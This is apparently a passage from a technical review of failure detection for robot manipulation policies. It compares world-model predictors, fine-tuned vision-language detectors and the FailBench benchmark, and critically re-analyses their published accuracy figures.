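| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, trained on tested policy |
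|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA | 0.64 | 0.90 | – |
| π0.5, real | ACT | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA, real | ACT | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| π0.5, real | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ACT, real | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

The failure predictor can work on a new policy, but not reliably. Both successful transfers were to ACT, a small policy trained from demonstrations. The team attributes the worst result to π0.5's ability to recover from mistakes. If π0.5 is told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, take the banana and then go back for the lion. ACT usually fails after missing the lion, so a predictor trained only on ACT may treat the recovery as a failure. This explanation seems plausible and suggests training the predictor on the policy with the most varied behaviour.

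The OpenVLA row reports a balanced accuracy of 0.90 but an AUROC of only 0.64. With a constant threshold, that balanced accuracy would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80, so much of the accuracy must come from the time-varying threshold. OpenVLA averages 287 calls per rollout and π0-FAST averages 49, so some of the alarms may depend more on elapsed time than on what the robot did.

All these transfers keep the same robot or simulator and largely the same tasks. The random splits in the main tests also put every task in the training data, so *Foresight* has no test on unseen tasks like SAFE's.

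### Sorting inspections into success, known failure and anomaly

A world model's prediction error can also serve as a failure score. A model trained only on successful recordings should predict less accurately when something else happens. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea twice in a system for reading industrial gauges with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with a movable camera.

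One world model was trained on successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a hidden needle or too wide a viewing angle. Each model had only 14 training videos, though both relied on a pretrained video encoder from NVIDIA. The score is the largest difference between the predicted and actual representation of the next frame. Conformal prediction sets a constant threshold for each model, using 45 successes for the first and 37 failures for the second.

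If the error is low for the success model and high for the failure model, the inspection counts as a success. The reverse counts as a known failure. If both errors are high, the system reports an anomaly, such as glare or blur. The published rule doesn't cover the case where both errors are low.

The test set had 135 videos of about ten seconds each. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the system correctly sorted 41 of 45 successes (91%), 34 of 37 known failures (92%) and 48 of 53 anomalies (91%). At the 95th percentile, accuracy on these groups fell to 76%, 89% and 77%. Ho and colleagues compared seven scores and three percentiles on these same videos, so the figures above 90% reflect a favourable combination of score and percentile and may not hold on new data.

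The distinction is useful because each outcome calls for a different response. Spot waits for the next command after a success, adds the gauge to a list to revisit after a known failure, and zooms in when an anomaly comes from a distant, blurry view. At the 95th percentile, the classifications came about two to three and a half seconds earlier in the video than a human observer's. But one classification on the robot took about three minutes, mostly because the video had to be sent to an outside server. The hardware test was an office demonstration with no separate accuracy figure.

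*Foresight* used the success half of this system as a baseline, called Gauge. Gauge scored an AUROC of 0.88 on LIBERO-Long, close to Foresight's, but only 0.61 on BEHAVIOR-1K. Foresight's advantage may come partly from its access to failed rollouts.

### The cost of a large world model

Each Foresight score takes 184 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, with the encoder and prediction network accounting for 183 of these. SAFE-LSTM takes 0.16 milliseconds. At 20 steps per second, a chunk of 16 actions lasts 0.8 seconds, which leaves enough time to compute a score. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so it would have to wait almost four steps for each score. The smaller processors on most robots would take longer, and the paper lists on-board use as a limitation.

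If the robot already runs a world model for another purpose, FARM's readout adds only 0.23 milliseconds. A slow world model can also be acceptable if the robot can pause, as when it inspects a gauge.

Errors in unfamiliar scenes are harder to deal with. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran policies inside seven world models, which generated the images the policies acted on, and compared the outcomes with those in a simulator or on a real robot. Part of the test used pairs of scenes that differed slightly, such as in an object's position, but in which the policy had very different success rates. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the models' responses understated this difference in success rates.

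These world models generate whole rollouts, so their errors can build up. Foresight returns to real images at every call, so its errors should be smaller. But if its world model fails to predict the effect of a shifted basket, the prediction can look like one from a successful rollout, and the failure score may stay low. A monitor based on prediction error is partly protected from this, because a wrong prediction raises its score once the next frame arrives. Foresight has no such check, but adding a distance measure like the one in Sirius-Fleet could provide one, though it would also cause more false alarms when a scene is new and harmless.

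## I-FailSense: training failure classifiers on top of a vision-language model

If a robot confidently moves the wrong cup, a detector can detect the failure only by comparing the robot's behaviour with the instruction. VLMs suit this task because they learn to relate text to images in training.

I-FailSense uses a VLM for this comparison and attaches small failure classifiers to the VLM's internal layers. Of the hybrids, it combines the learned predictor and the VLM most closely, because the classifiers use the VLM's activations as input, much as SAFE uses the policy's. I-FailSense needs only a recording and the instruction, not access to the policy. It classifies the whole recording after the attempt.

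### From success questions to simulated failures

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a short video, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained DeepMind's VLM Flamingo on human answers to such questions, and it beat purpose-built reward models when the wording or the camera view differed from the training data. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA* (a preprint later published at ICLR 2025), generated failures in simulation because recorded ones were scarce. Their tool alters successful demonstrations from the RLBench simulator in one of seven ways, by leaving the gripper open, loosening the grip, shifting or rotating a movement, omitting a rotation, changing the order of the steps or swapping the target object. They used 49,000 of the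 resulting image-question pairs, from 79 tasks, to train a 13-billion-parameter VLM to judge whether a step succeeded and, if not, explain why.

On ten RLBench tasks not used in training, AHA's yes-or-no accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt. On RoboFail, a set of real-robot failures, AHA scored 0.64 and GPT-4o scored 0.57. AHA also scored perfectly on 130 pairs from a second simulator, ManiSkill. But that test was probably easy, because the same tool had produced those failures and GPT-4o with five examples scored 0.97.

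### A sensible action that nobody asked for

Six of AHA's seven kinds of failure are control errors, such as a missed grasp. The seventh, acting on the wrong object, belongs to a broader class that *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) calls semantic misalignment, in which the robot does something meaningful that doesn't match the instruction. For example, it may rotate the correct cube right instead of left, which would look fine to someone who saw the video but not the instruction.

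Such failures are easy to produce because no robot has to fail. Grislain and colleagues took successful demonstrations and paired half of them with a wrong instruction from the same category of task, so a video of a robot lifting a red block might come with an instruction to lift the blue one. The demonstrations came from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks, about 150 demonstrations per task and 11 wordings of each instruction. Both halves contain the same kind of video, so a classifier can't do well by judging the video alone.

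However, the training videos only show people controlling the robot competently. They include no dropped objects and none of the hesitation a policy might show when it reaches for the wrong cup.

### Adapters, blocks and a vote

I-FailSense builds on a 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, an open VLM from Google. It arranges frames from the recording in a single grid image, with one row per camera and one column per time step, and gives the VLM this image along with the instruction.

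In the first training stage, the VLM learns to output a word for success or failure. The image encoder stays fixed, the layer that passes its output to the language model is trainable, and the language model gets low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it contains 4 million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 8 contain 32,000 in total. Training B and A instead of W saves memory and preserves most of what the VLM has already learned.

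The second stage freezes the VLM, including its adapters, and trains three classifiers called FS blocks. They read the activations of three layers spaced evenly through the language model. Each block uses attention to condense a layer's vectors into one and then outputs a probability of success. Unlike SAFE, the blocks can use information that is clearer in the middle of the network than at its end.

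A weighted vote produces the final answer. The VLM's own answer gets two votes and each of the three blocks gets one, and the recording counts as a success if at least three of the five votes are for success. The blocks therefore change the result only when all three disagree with the VLM.

### What the blocks add

These are the accuracies on CALVIN recordings, about half of them with a wrong instruction:

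| Model | One camera | Two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, no further training | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 0.576 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further training | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| I-FailSense, first stage only | 0.857 | 0.823 |
| I-FailSense, blocks and vote included | 0.906 | 0.882 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, which raises PaliGemma 2 from chance to above 0.8. The blocks and the vote add another five or six points.

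The published precision and recall fit a test set of 106 successes and 97 failures, so we can work out where those points come from. With one camera, the first-stage VLM recognised 91 successes and 83 failures. I-FailSense, which adds the blocks and the vote, recognised 100 successes and 84 failures. The false alarm rate thus fell from 14% to 6%, while the true positive rate hardly changed. With two cameras, I-FailSense recognised 11 more successes and one more failure than the VLM. Fewer false alarms are useful, but adding the blocks and the vote barely increased the number of failures detected.

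Grislain and colleagues didn't test the classifier blocks without the VLM's vote, so the ablation shows that the combination beats the VLM alone but doesn't show whether it beats the blocks alone.

### Transfer to other failures and to real robots

Training on swapped instructions might also help the model detect control errors, since both tasks require checking whether the movement fits the instruction. Duan and colleagues had not released their dataset, so Grislain and colleagues followed the same procedure to produce 400 failures, about 85% of them control errors. I-FailSense flagged 89% of these failures without further training. Duan and colleagues had reported 70% for AHA on their own test set.

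This test contains no successes, so a model that called every recording a failure would score 100%. I-FailSense may be biased in this direction. On real DROID recordings, again with half the instructions swapped, the version trained only in simulation used two cameras and correctly flagged 127 of 138 failures, but it also flagged 94 of 138 successes as failures. If I-FailSense tends to answer "failure" in any unfamiliar scene, that alone could explain much of the 89%.

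Grislain and colleagues then retrained the blocks on 6,000 DROID examples and kept the adapters trained in simulation. Accuracy with two cameras rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.75 without any failure training, though it has more than twice as many parameters.

### More kinds of failure, with reasons

*Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak transfer of earlier detectors to narrow training data. The team trained its detector, Guardian, on more than 30,000 examples from RLBench and BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings. They created failures in simulation by altering the robot's actions, as in AHA. For real recordings, they either changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.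 They also produced plans with missing or misordered steps for Guardian to reject before the robot moves.

A larger VLM, given the correct answer and the cause of the failure, wrote a chain of reasoning for each example. Guardian, an InternVL3 model with 8 billion parameters, learns to write similar reasoning before it answers.

On real recordings of single steps, Guardian's accuracy was 0.86 on RoboFail and 0.85 on RoboVQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for GPT-4o. Both models scored 0.77 on UR5-Fail, which Guardian's team recorded. This is a good result for a small open model, but the lead over a general VLM from 2024 is modest, and RoboFail has only 153 such examples.

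In the ablations, the training data and image format appear to matter more than the reasoning. Without fine-tuning, InternVL3 averaged 0.65 on RoboFail over plans and executed steps. Fine-tuning on simulated data alone raised this to 0.69, on real data alone to 0.71, and on both to 0.78. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy on executed steps from 0.80 to 0.83 across all test sets, but took 4.3 seconds per example instead of 0.68. Processing each image separately instead of in a grid helped more, raising accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83 with several cameras. I-FailSense uses a grid, which may be why a second camera lowered its accuracy on CALVIN.

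Pacaud and colleagues also tested whether the judgments help a robot. After each step, the detector decided whether the robot should go on or try again, up to three times. The team ran 60 real attempts under normal conditions and 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects:

| Detector | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3 without fine-tuning | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
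| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The model without fine-tuning helped when things went wrong but seems to have spoiled some attempts that were going well. Guardian helped in both conditions. Retries alone can't explain the difference between the two detectors, because both could trigger them.

### Many labels and few explanations

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARMOR, which is designed for cases where success and failure labels are easier to collect than explanations. For example, a warehouse can automatically log whether a robot delivered an item, but a person has to write down why it didn't. Like I-FailSense, ARMOR attaches a classifier to a VLM's internal layers, in this case the first four layers of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The VLM's ordinary text output provides the explanation.

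ARMOR outputs a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation, then refines them over several rounds. Both go into the next round's prompt, so each can correct the other. During training, every recording provides feedback on the verdict, but only those with a written explanation provide it on the explanation as well. In use, ARMOR runs three randomly varied chains of rounds in parallel and chooses the one with the lowest entropy, where the model is most certain. It stops when another round no longer lowers the entropy.

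The test sets contain equal numbers of successes and failures. "Text-only training" means ordinary fine-tuning of the same VLM on the same data, with the verdict as part of the text:

| Test set | Claude 3.7 with three examples | Text-only training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, new tasks | 0.561 | 0.726 | 0.917 |
| ManiSkill | 0.625 | 0.490 | 0.990 |
| Sparrow, real warehouse | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.733 |
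| ARMBench, real warehouse | 0.650 | 0.495 | 0.725 |

The refinement adds little to detection. On RLBench, a version with the separate classifier but no refinement reached 0.897, and the refinement added two points, or six of the 300 test recordings. The larger increase, from 0.726 to 0.897, came with the classifier. Some of that increase may be due to formatting, because Qi and colleagues counted a text answer as wrong if it didn't follow the required layout. Even so, the result supports I-FailSense's basic idea that a VLM's activations can hold more information about failure than its written answer.

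Refinement mainly improves the explanations, whose score for agreement with the reference rose from 0.460 to 0.718. The explanations can still be wrong when the verdict is right. In one ARMBench recording, the cover came off a book. ARMOR reported a failure in every round, but it first attributed it to a collision, later to a wrong destination, and never mentioned the cover.

### Saving labels with unlabelled recordings

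*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, while the robot is still working, which phase of the task it is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. It bases these estimates on the last eight time steps. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues first trained the image encoder of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, mainly to predict the features of future images from the current images, the robot's state and its commands. They also trained it to infer the commands from the change between images and to fill in hidden parts of the present image. They then fine-tuned the VLM on 52 or 100 labelled recordings from four tasks.

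The headline accuracy of 93.1% with 52 recordings is for naming the phase, such as picking or placing. For failures, Ajith and colleagues report average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct over all possible thresholds:

| Model | 52 labelled recordings | 100 labelled recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, same fine-tuning | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Robometer, same fine-tuning | 59.4% | 67.7% |
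| RoboMonitor | 45.9% | 72.0% |

Robometer is a VLM that had already learned to score robot progress from recordings that included failures. With 52 labelled recordings, predictive pretraining didn't improve failure detection, and Robometer performed much better than RoboMonitor. This may be because the unlabelled recordings mostly show normal operation, which teaches a model what the phases look like but not what goes wrong. RoboMonitor outperformed Robometer only with 100 labelled recordings, so pretraining reduces the need for labels more for phases and task completion than for failures.

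In live use, RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures on a real two-armed robot and 11 of 12 in simulation, taking about 0.2 seconds per judgment. The real robot recovered from 13 of the 15 and completed 35 of 40 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery. At least 50 of the 80 trials had no failure, and with zero false alarms in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### How close the tests are to the training data

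Most of the high figures for these detectors come from recordings that resemble the training data. Entries are accuracies unless marked otherwise:

| Detector | Close to the training data | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.70 (new tasks, same simulator) | 0.64 (RoboFail) |
| I-FailSense, two cameras | 0.88 (same simulator) | 0.62 (DROID, no retraining) |
| Guardian, plans and steps | 0.85 and 0.88 (new examples from its two sources) | 0.78 to 0.85 (three real-world benchmarks) |
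| ARMOR | 0.92 (new tasks, same simulator) | No such test |
| RoboMonitor | 72.0% average precision (same four tasks) | No such test |

ARMOR's training data for the ManiSkill and ARMBench tests came mostly from other sources but included 600 recordings with explanations from the test source itself, so these are not pure transfer tests. For ARMBench, Qi and colleagues varied the number of local recordings while keeping the 3,000 recordings from the other warehouse setup the same. Accuracy rose from 0.62 with 100 local recordings to 0.64 with 300, 0.73 with 600 and 0.81 with 1,500. A company that installed ARMOR at a new site would have to expect a similar need for local data.

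Guardian has the best evidence of transfer, but UR5-Fail isn't fully independent of Guardian's training data, because the team generated the faulty plans in both by the same method. Guardian's accuracy on plans was 0.89 on UR5-Fail and 0.70 on RoboFail, which has only 30 plans.

Pacaud and colleagues also ran I-FailSense on their three benchmarks. The released model scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on executed steps, which is about chance. After retraining on Guardian's data, it scored 0.76 on RoboFail, 0.55 on UR5-Fail and 0.58 on RoboVQA, 10 to 27 points below Guardian. Guardian is a larger model and sees each image separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks. However, the blocks clearly didn't make up for those differences. No VLM-based detector came close to 0.9 on FailBench's independent recordings, so results from a detector's own developers may also be optimistic.

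## FailBench: how accurately vision-language models judge robot attempts

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues published in September 2026, tests detectors on many robots, camera positions and kinds of failure. It contains 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Each comes with an instruction, a recording and the success or failure label from the original source.

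### Recordings, detectors and scoring

Three quarters of the failures were unintentional and happened when a policy or a person steering the arm got the task wrong. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose, as in the BotFails recordings of kitchen-style tasks, or researchers constructed the failure from existing recordings. Six of the real sources were collected to compare policies, test reward models or train robots in general, rather than to test failure detectors.

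The team sampled 1,176 failed attempts and 1,021 successful ones. They checked about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. For three sources, they also left out attempts that fell between success and failure. Excluding unclear cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model used in practice would have to judge those cases too.

The 13 detectors are six general VLMs, two VLMs trained for robot work but not for failure detection, and five models fine-tuned to detect failures. Each used its developers' recommended prompt and settings where available, and received either the video or 32 evenly spaced frames. The main score is the average of the balanced accuracies on 13 of the 14 sources. The other source contains only failures, so its balanced accuracy is undefined.

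| Detector | Type | Mean over 13 sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
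| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| I-FailSense | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best detector is wrong about one time in four, and its accuracy ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source. Results from a single source can therefore be misleading. For example, Navasardyan and colleagues cite an earlier balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on attempts by one family of robot policies, but its mean on FailBench is 0.69.

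The assembly recordings show people using a robot arm to put parts onto a standard task board and take them off again. Success there can depend on whether a part is fully seated, which is hard to see. Detectors do much better when the outcome is clear from which object moved and where it went. Navasardyan and colleagues base this explanation on reading a small share of the errors, and they haven't labelled the recordings in a way that would let them test it. They also suggest that the models may not know this board. Models can score slightly above 0.60 on these recordings. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.61 in a later run and a still poor 0.65 when the team blacked out everything around the relevant part of the image.

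### Fine-tuned detectors and their base models

Given the same prompts and inputs, all five failure detectors scored below the general models they were built from. Three scored substantially lower. ViFailback-8B scored 0.587 against 0.675 for its base model, RoboReward-8B scored 0.619 against 0.675 for the same base family, and RoboFAC-7B scored 0.514 against 0.555.

The other two fine-tuned models practically tied with their base models. I-FailSense scored 0.503 and its base model 0.506, but the base model was already at chance, so fine-tuning had little room to lower the score. Guardian scored 0.627 and its base model 0.629. Guardian's average includes two sources from its own developers, on which it did far better than the base model. Without these, it scored 0.596 and the base model 0.639. So fine-tuning made Guardian more accurate on recordings like those it was trained on, but less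 accurate on average on the others.

FailBench also explains RoboFAC-7B's high published accuracy. The model's developers reported 80.6% on real recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model correctly identified all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

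### Why voting helps so little

Combining detectors raised the score only slightly. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in the same comparison. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55. The gain was small even though the detectors mostly make different mistakes, which should let a vote correct many of them. Navasardyan and colleagues measured this overlap for every pair of detectors by dividing the number of recordings both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The ratio is 1 if both get exactly the same recordings wrong and 0 if they have no errors in common. It averaged 0.28 over all 78 pairs.

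This is partly because the average includes detectors whose output is almost always the same. RoboFAC-7B nearly always outputs "failure" and Qwen3-VL-2B nearly always outputs "success", so one is wrong on successes and the other on failures. The overlap between their errors is 0.04, about as low as possible, but combining them would still be useless.

The good detectors also share more errors than their overlap figure suggests. Across all recordings, Gemini 3 Flash is wrong on about 26% and Gemma-4-31B on about 24%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.26 × 0.24 ≈ 6% of recordings and at least one on 44%, an overlap of 0.14. The measured overlap is 0.27, which means both are wrong on about 11% of recordings, nearly twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

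A majority vote is wrong whenever at least two of its three members are. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the third member, the published overlaps imply that the three pairs are jointly wrong on about 10.6%, 13.2% and 10.6% of recordings. All three are wrong on 134 recordings, or 6.1%. Adding up the pairs counts these 134 three times, so two of the three copies have to come off:

10.6 + 13.2 + 10.6 − 2 × 6.1 = 22.2%.

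That matches the vote's score of 0.78. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. Even then the gain would have been moderate, because the third detector is clearly weaker than the other two.

At least one of the three models is right on 94% of recordings, which leaves plenty of room for a better combination. But voting doesn't show which model is right when they disagree. A hybrid of a learned predictor and a VLM has the same problem, even if their errors rarely overlap. It needs some sign of which judgment to trust in a given case, or components that use different evidence. The three models all saw the same images, so none had evidence of a contact that the camera didn't show. A predictor that uses the policy's activations or the forces on the gripper might have that evidence, but FailBench doesn't include one. Four of its sources recorded force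 or sound, but the test didn't use that data.

### Leaning toward success

Gemma-4-31B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Navasardyan and colleagues read a selection of these traces. The model often wrote down the reason for doubt but still labeled the attempt a success. In one recording, an apple falls from the gripper before it reaches the bowl and never appears again, but the trace describes it as being in the bowl. In another, the model answered "success" when one camera seemed to show grapes between the gripper's jaws but two others showed them still on the table. The team concludes that detectors tend to label attempts as successes when the evidence is ambiguous.

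The published error overlaps support a bias toward success for Gemini 3 Flash but not for Gemma. RoboFAC-7B is wrong on nearly all successes and hardly any failures, so a detector that shares many errors with it must be rejecting many successes. Its error overlap is 0.11 with Gemini and 0.28 with Gemma. Combined with the pooled accuracies, these figures imply that Gemini judged roughly 420 failures to be successes and 160 successes to be failures, while Gemma made roughly 170 and 340 of these errors, respectively. Gemma's traces suggested a bias toward success, but it errs more often in the opposite direction, so the traces may be a poor sample of its mistakes.

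GPT-5 also tended to judge attempts as failures in a test reported in *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a world model for robots. On 100 real recordings, it rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. The prompt told it to answer "success" only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may have made it stricter. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each model and prompt. The direction matters because a lenient judge lets failures into the training data, while a strict one makes a robot repeat tasks it has already done.

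Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help. Gemma's reasoning traces averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This is weak evidence on its own, since a difficult recording could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, ran a better test by giving the same recordings to Gemini 3.1 at three reasoning settings. Accuracy was 51% at the lowest setting, 47% at the middle and 48% at the highest.

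### Cropping to the part that matters

In an image of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore first give a VLM four frames and the instruction, and it draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The detector then judges the recording cropped to that rectangle. Images from moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist, are not cropped.

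With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgments and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But about half of the net gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where the objects are small and the view is wide. Accuracy fell on three other sources, by up to 4.5 points.

Gemma gained about two points from cropping to Gemini's rectangles but less than one from cropping to its own. Blacking out the surroundings worked nearly as well as cropping, while enlarging the cropped image back to full size removed most of the gain. Cropping seems to help by removing distractions rather than by showing more detail. On contact-rich assembly, cropping added only two or three points for either model.

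### Newer models

FailBench didn't include the strongest models available by mid-2026. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several later ones, along with RoboJev-27B, a detector that Chen fine-tuned from an open VLM called JEV-27B-VL. One test set has 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, a low-cost model that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The other has 459 attempts from labs and robot setups that do not. The values are balanced accuracies:

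| Judge | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arms | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.933 | 0.778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.928 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 0.925 | 0.744 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 10 | 0.881 | 0.794 |
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 0.952 | 0.782 |

On the SO-101 set, JEV-27B-VL and RoboJev-27B also received final frames from two other cameras.

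The scores above 0.9 are much higher than any on FailBench's SO-101 recordings, where Gemma led with 0.78. Both sets of recordings come from ArmnetBench, but FailBench used only attempts by π0.5, the most successful policy, while Chen used attempts by seven policies. A weaker policy's failures may be easier to spot. The newer models have probably improved, but these figures don't show by how much.

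On the second set, even the newest models are wrong in at least one case in five. They may need more than four frames, which can miss a brief slip or contact. RoboJev and JEV-27B-VL can be compared more fairly because both received the same images. Fine-tuning added seven points on the SO-101 set and none on the other, a pattern Guardian also showed on FailBench. Chen also cautions that the test sets could be inspected during model development, and some of RoboJev's training labels came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

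Guru and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could identify how a robot's attempt failed, which is harder than judging whether it succeeded. In their simulated task, a robot has to pick up one object from a cluttered scene. They labelled each of 611 attempts by three policies as a success, no grasp attempt, the wrong object, a collision with clutter or a failed grasp. Each judge saw eight frames and a picture of the target. The best accuracy was 52%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 29%.

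This result understates some judges' ability to detect failure, because a judge that mistakes a failed grasp for a collision still knows that the robot failed. The published counts also allow the answers to be scored as success or failure:

| Judge | Accuracy, five labels | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Balanced accuracy, success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 51% | 77 of 92 | 403 of 519 | 0.81 |
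| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 52% | 12 of 92 | 510 of 519 | 0.56 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for robotics, and Gemini 3.1 perform almost equally on five labels but very differently as failure detectors. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified 62 of the 92 successes as failed grasps. Gemini 3.1 made the opposite error, classifying 74 of the 159 failed grasps as successes. Both had trouble telling whether the gripper held the object, as FailBench's results on contact would suggest.

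A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 can also be wrong in most of its "success" verdicts when successes are rare. The policies succeeded in only 15% of these attempts, and 116 of the 193 attempts that Gemini 3.1 judged successful were failures. Someone who used the model to select successful attempts for training would get a dataset that was 60% failures.

### Warnings before anything goes wrong

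All these tests use finished recordings, so they can't show whether a VLM would notice trouble in time. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (November 2026) studied this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* for mobile robots, which mainly have to avoid hitting people and obstacles. They used 25 recordings with 34,912 labelled frames from three datasets. The HuRoN and PAL Robotics datasets contain recordings of robots indoors, and CrowdBot contains recordings of a robot among pedestrians outdoors.

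Each frame counts as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, depending mostly on the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. On the PAL robot, for example, less than 0.35 metres is unsafe and less than 0.80 metres is potentially unsafe. The team tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without further training. The models received between 2 and 32 recent frames, with or without the robot's motion and laser distance readings.

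The highest accuracy was 73.4%, from Qwen with camera images alone. Always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No model in any setting recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

Farooq and colleagues argue that recognising danger at the last moment matters less than warning of it, so they also counted an answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning. They calculated how long the robot would need to react and brake, plus a safety margin. A warning was too late if it left less time than this. It was actionable if it left enough time but came no more than a set interval earlier, and anything before that was too early. They report these categories instead of an average lead time. With an interval of five seconds, the 86 unsafe events divide as follows:

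| Model and input | Frames | Accuracy | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, camera | 2 | 66% | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, camera | 6 | 54% | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, camera and sensors | 30 | 57% | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, camera and sensors | 6 | 70% | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, camera and sensors | 32 | 73% | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL warned before up to 84 of the 86 events, but at most 19 of the warnings in any setting came at a useful time, and at most 9 did with an interval of one second. The high coverage is weak evidence that InternVL can predict unsafe events, because a model that warned constantly would also miss none. The timing analysis doesn't count warnings with no unsafe event after them, and InternVL's low accuracy is consistent with frequent warnings of this kind.

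The study compares VLMs only with one another. A simple alarm triggered by measured distance would be a natural baseline, since distance largely determines the labels and a laser sensor measures it directly. The results also provide little evidence about robot arms, whose failures often involve contact instead of distance.

Qwen was more confident when it was right, with a correlation of about 0.3 between confidence and correctness when it used only camera images. InternVL, which gave the most warnings, was often more confident when it was wrong, with correlations as low as −0.52. A hybrid that used InternVL's confidence to settle disagreements would tend to accept its wrong judgments.

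## Sentinel: a statistical monitor and a vision-language model side by side

A hybrid can raise an alarm whenever either of its parts does, without having to settle disagreements between them. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, an early hybrid of this kind. One part computes a statistical score from the policy's planned actions, and the other is a general VLM that takes a video of the attempt as input. The VLM results come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models of that year, and a current VLM might do much better.

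### Erratic failures and progress failures

Sentinel divides failures into two categories. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. For example, it may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until the arm hits it. In a progress failure, the policy sticks to its plan, but the plan doesn't complete the task. The robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place.

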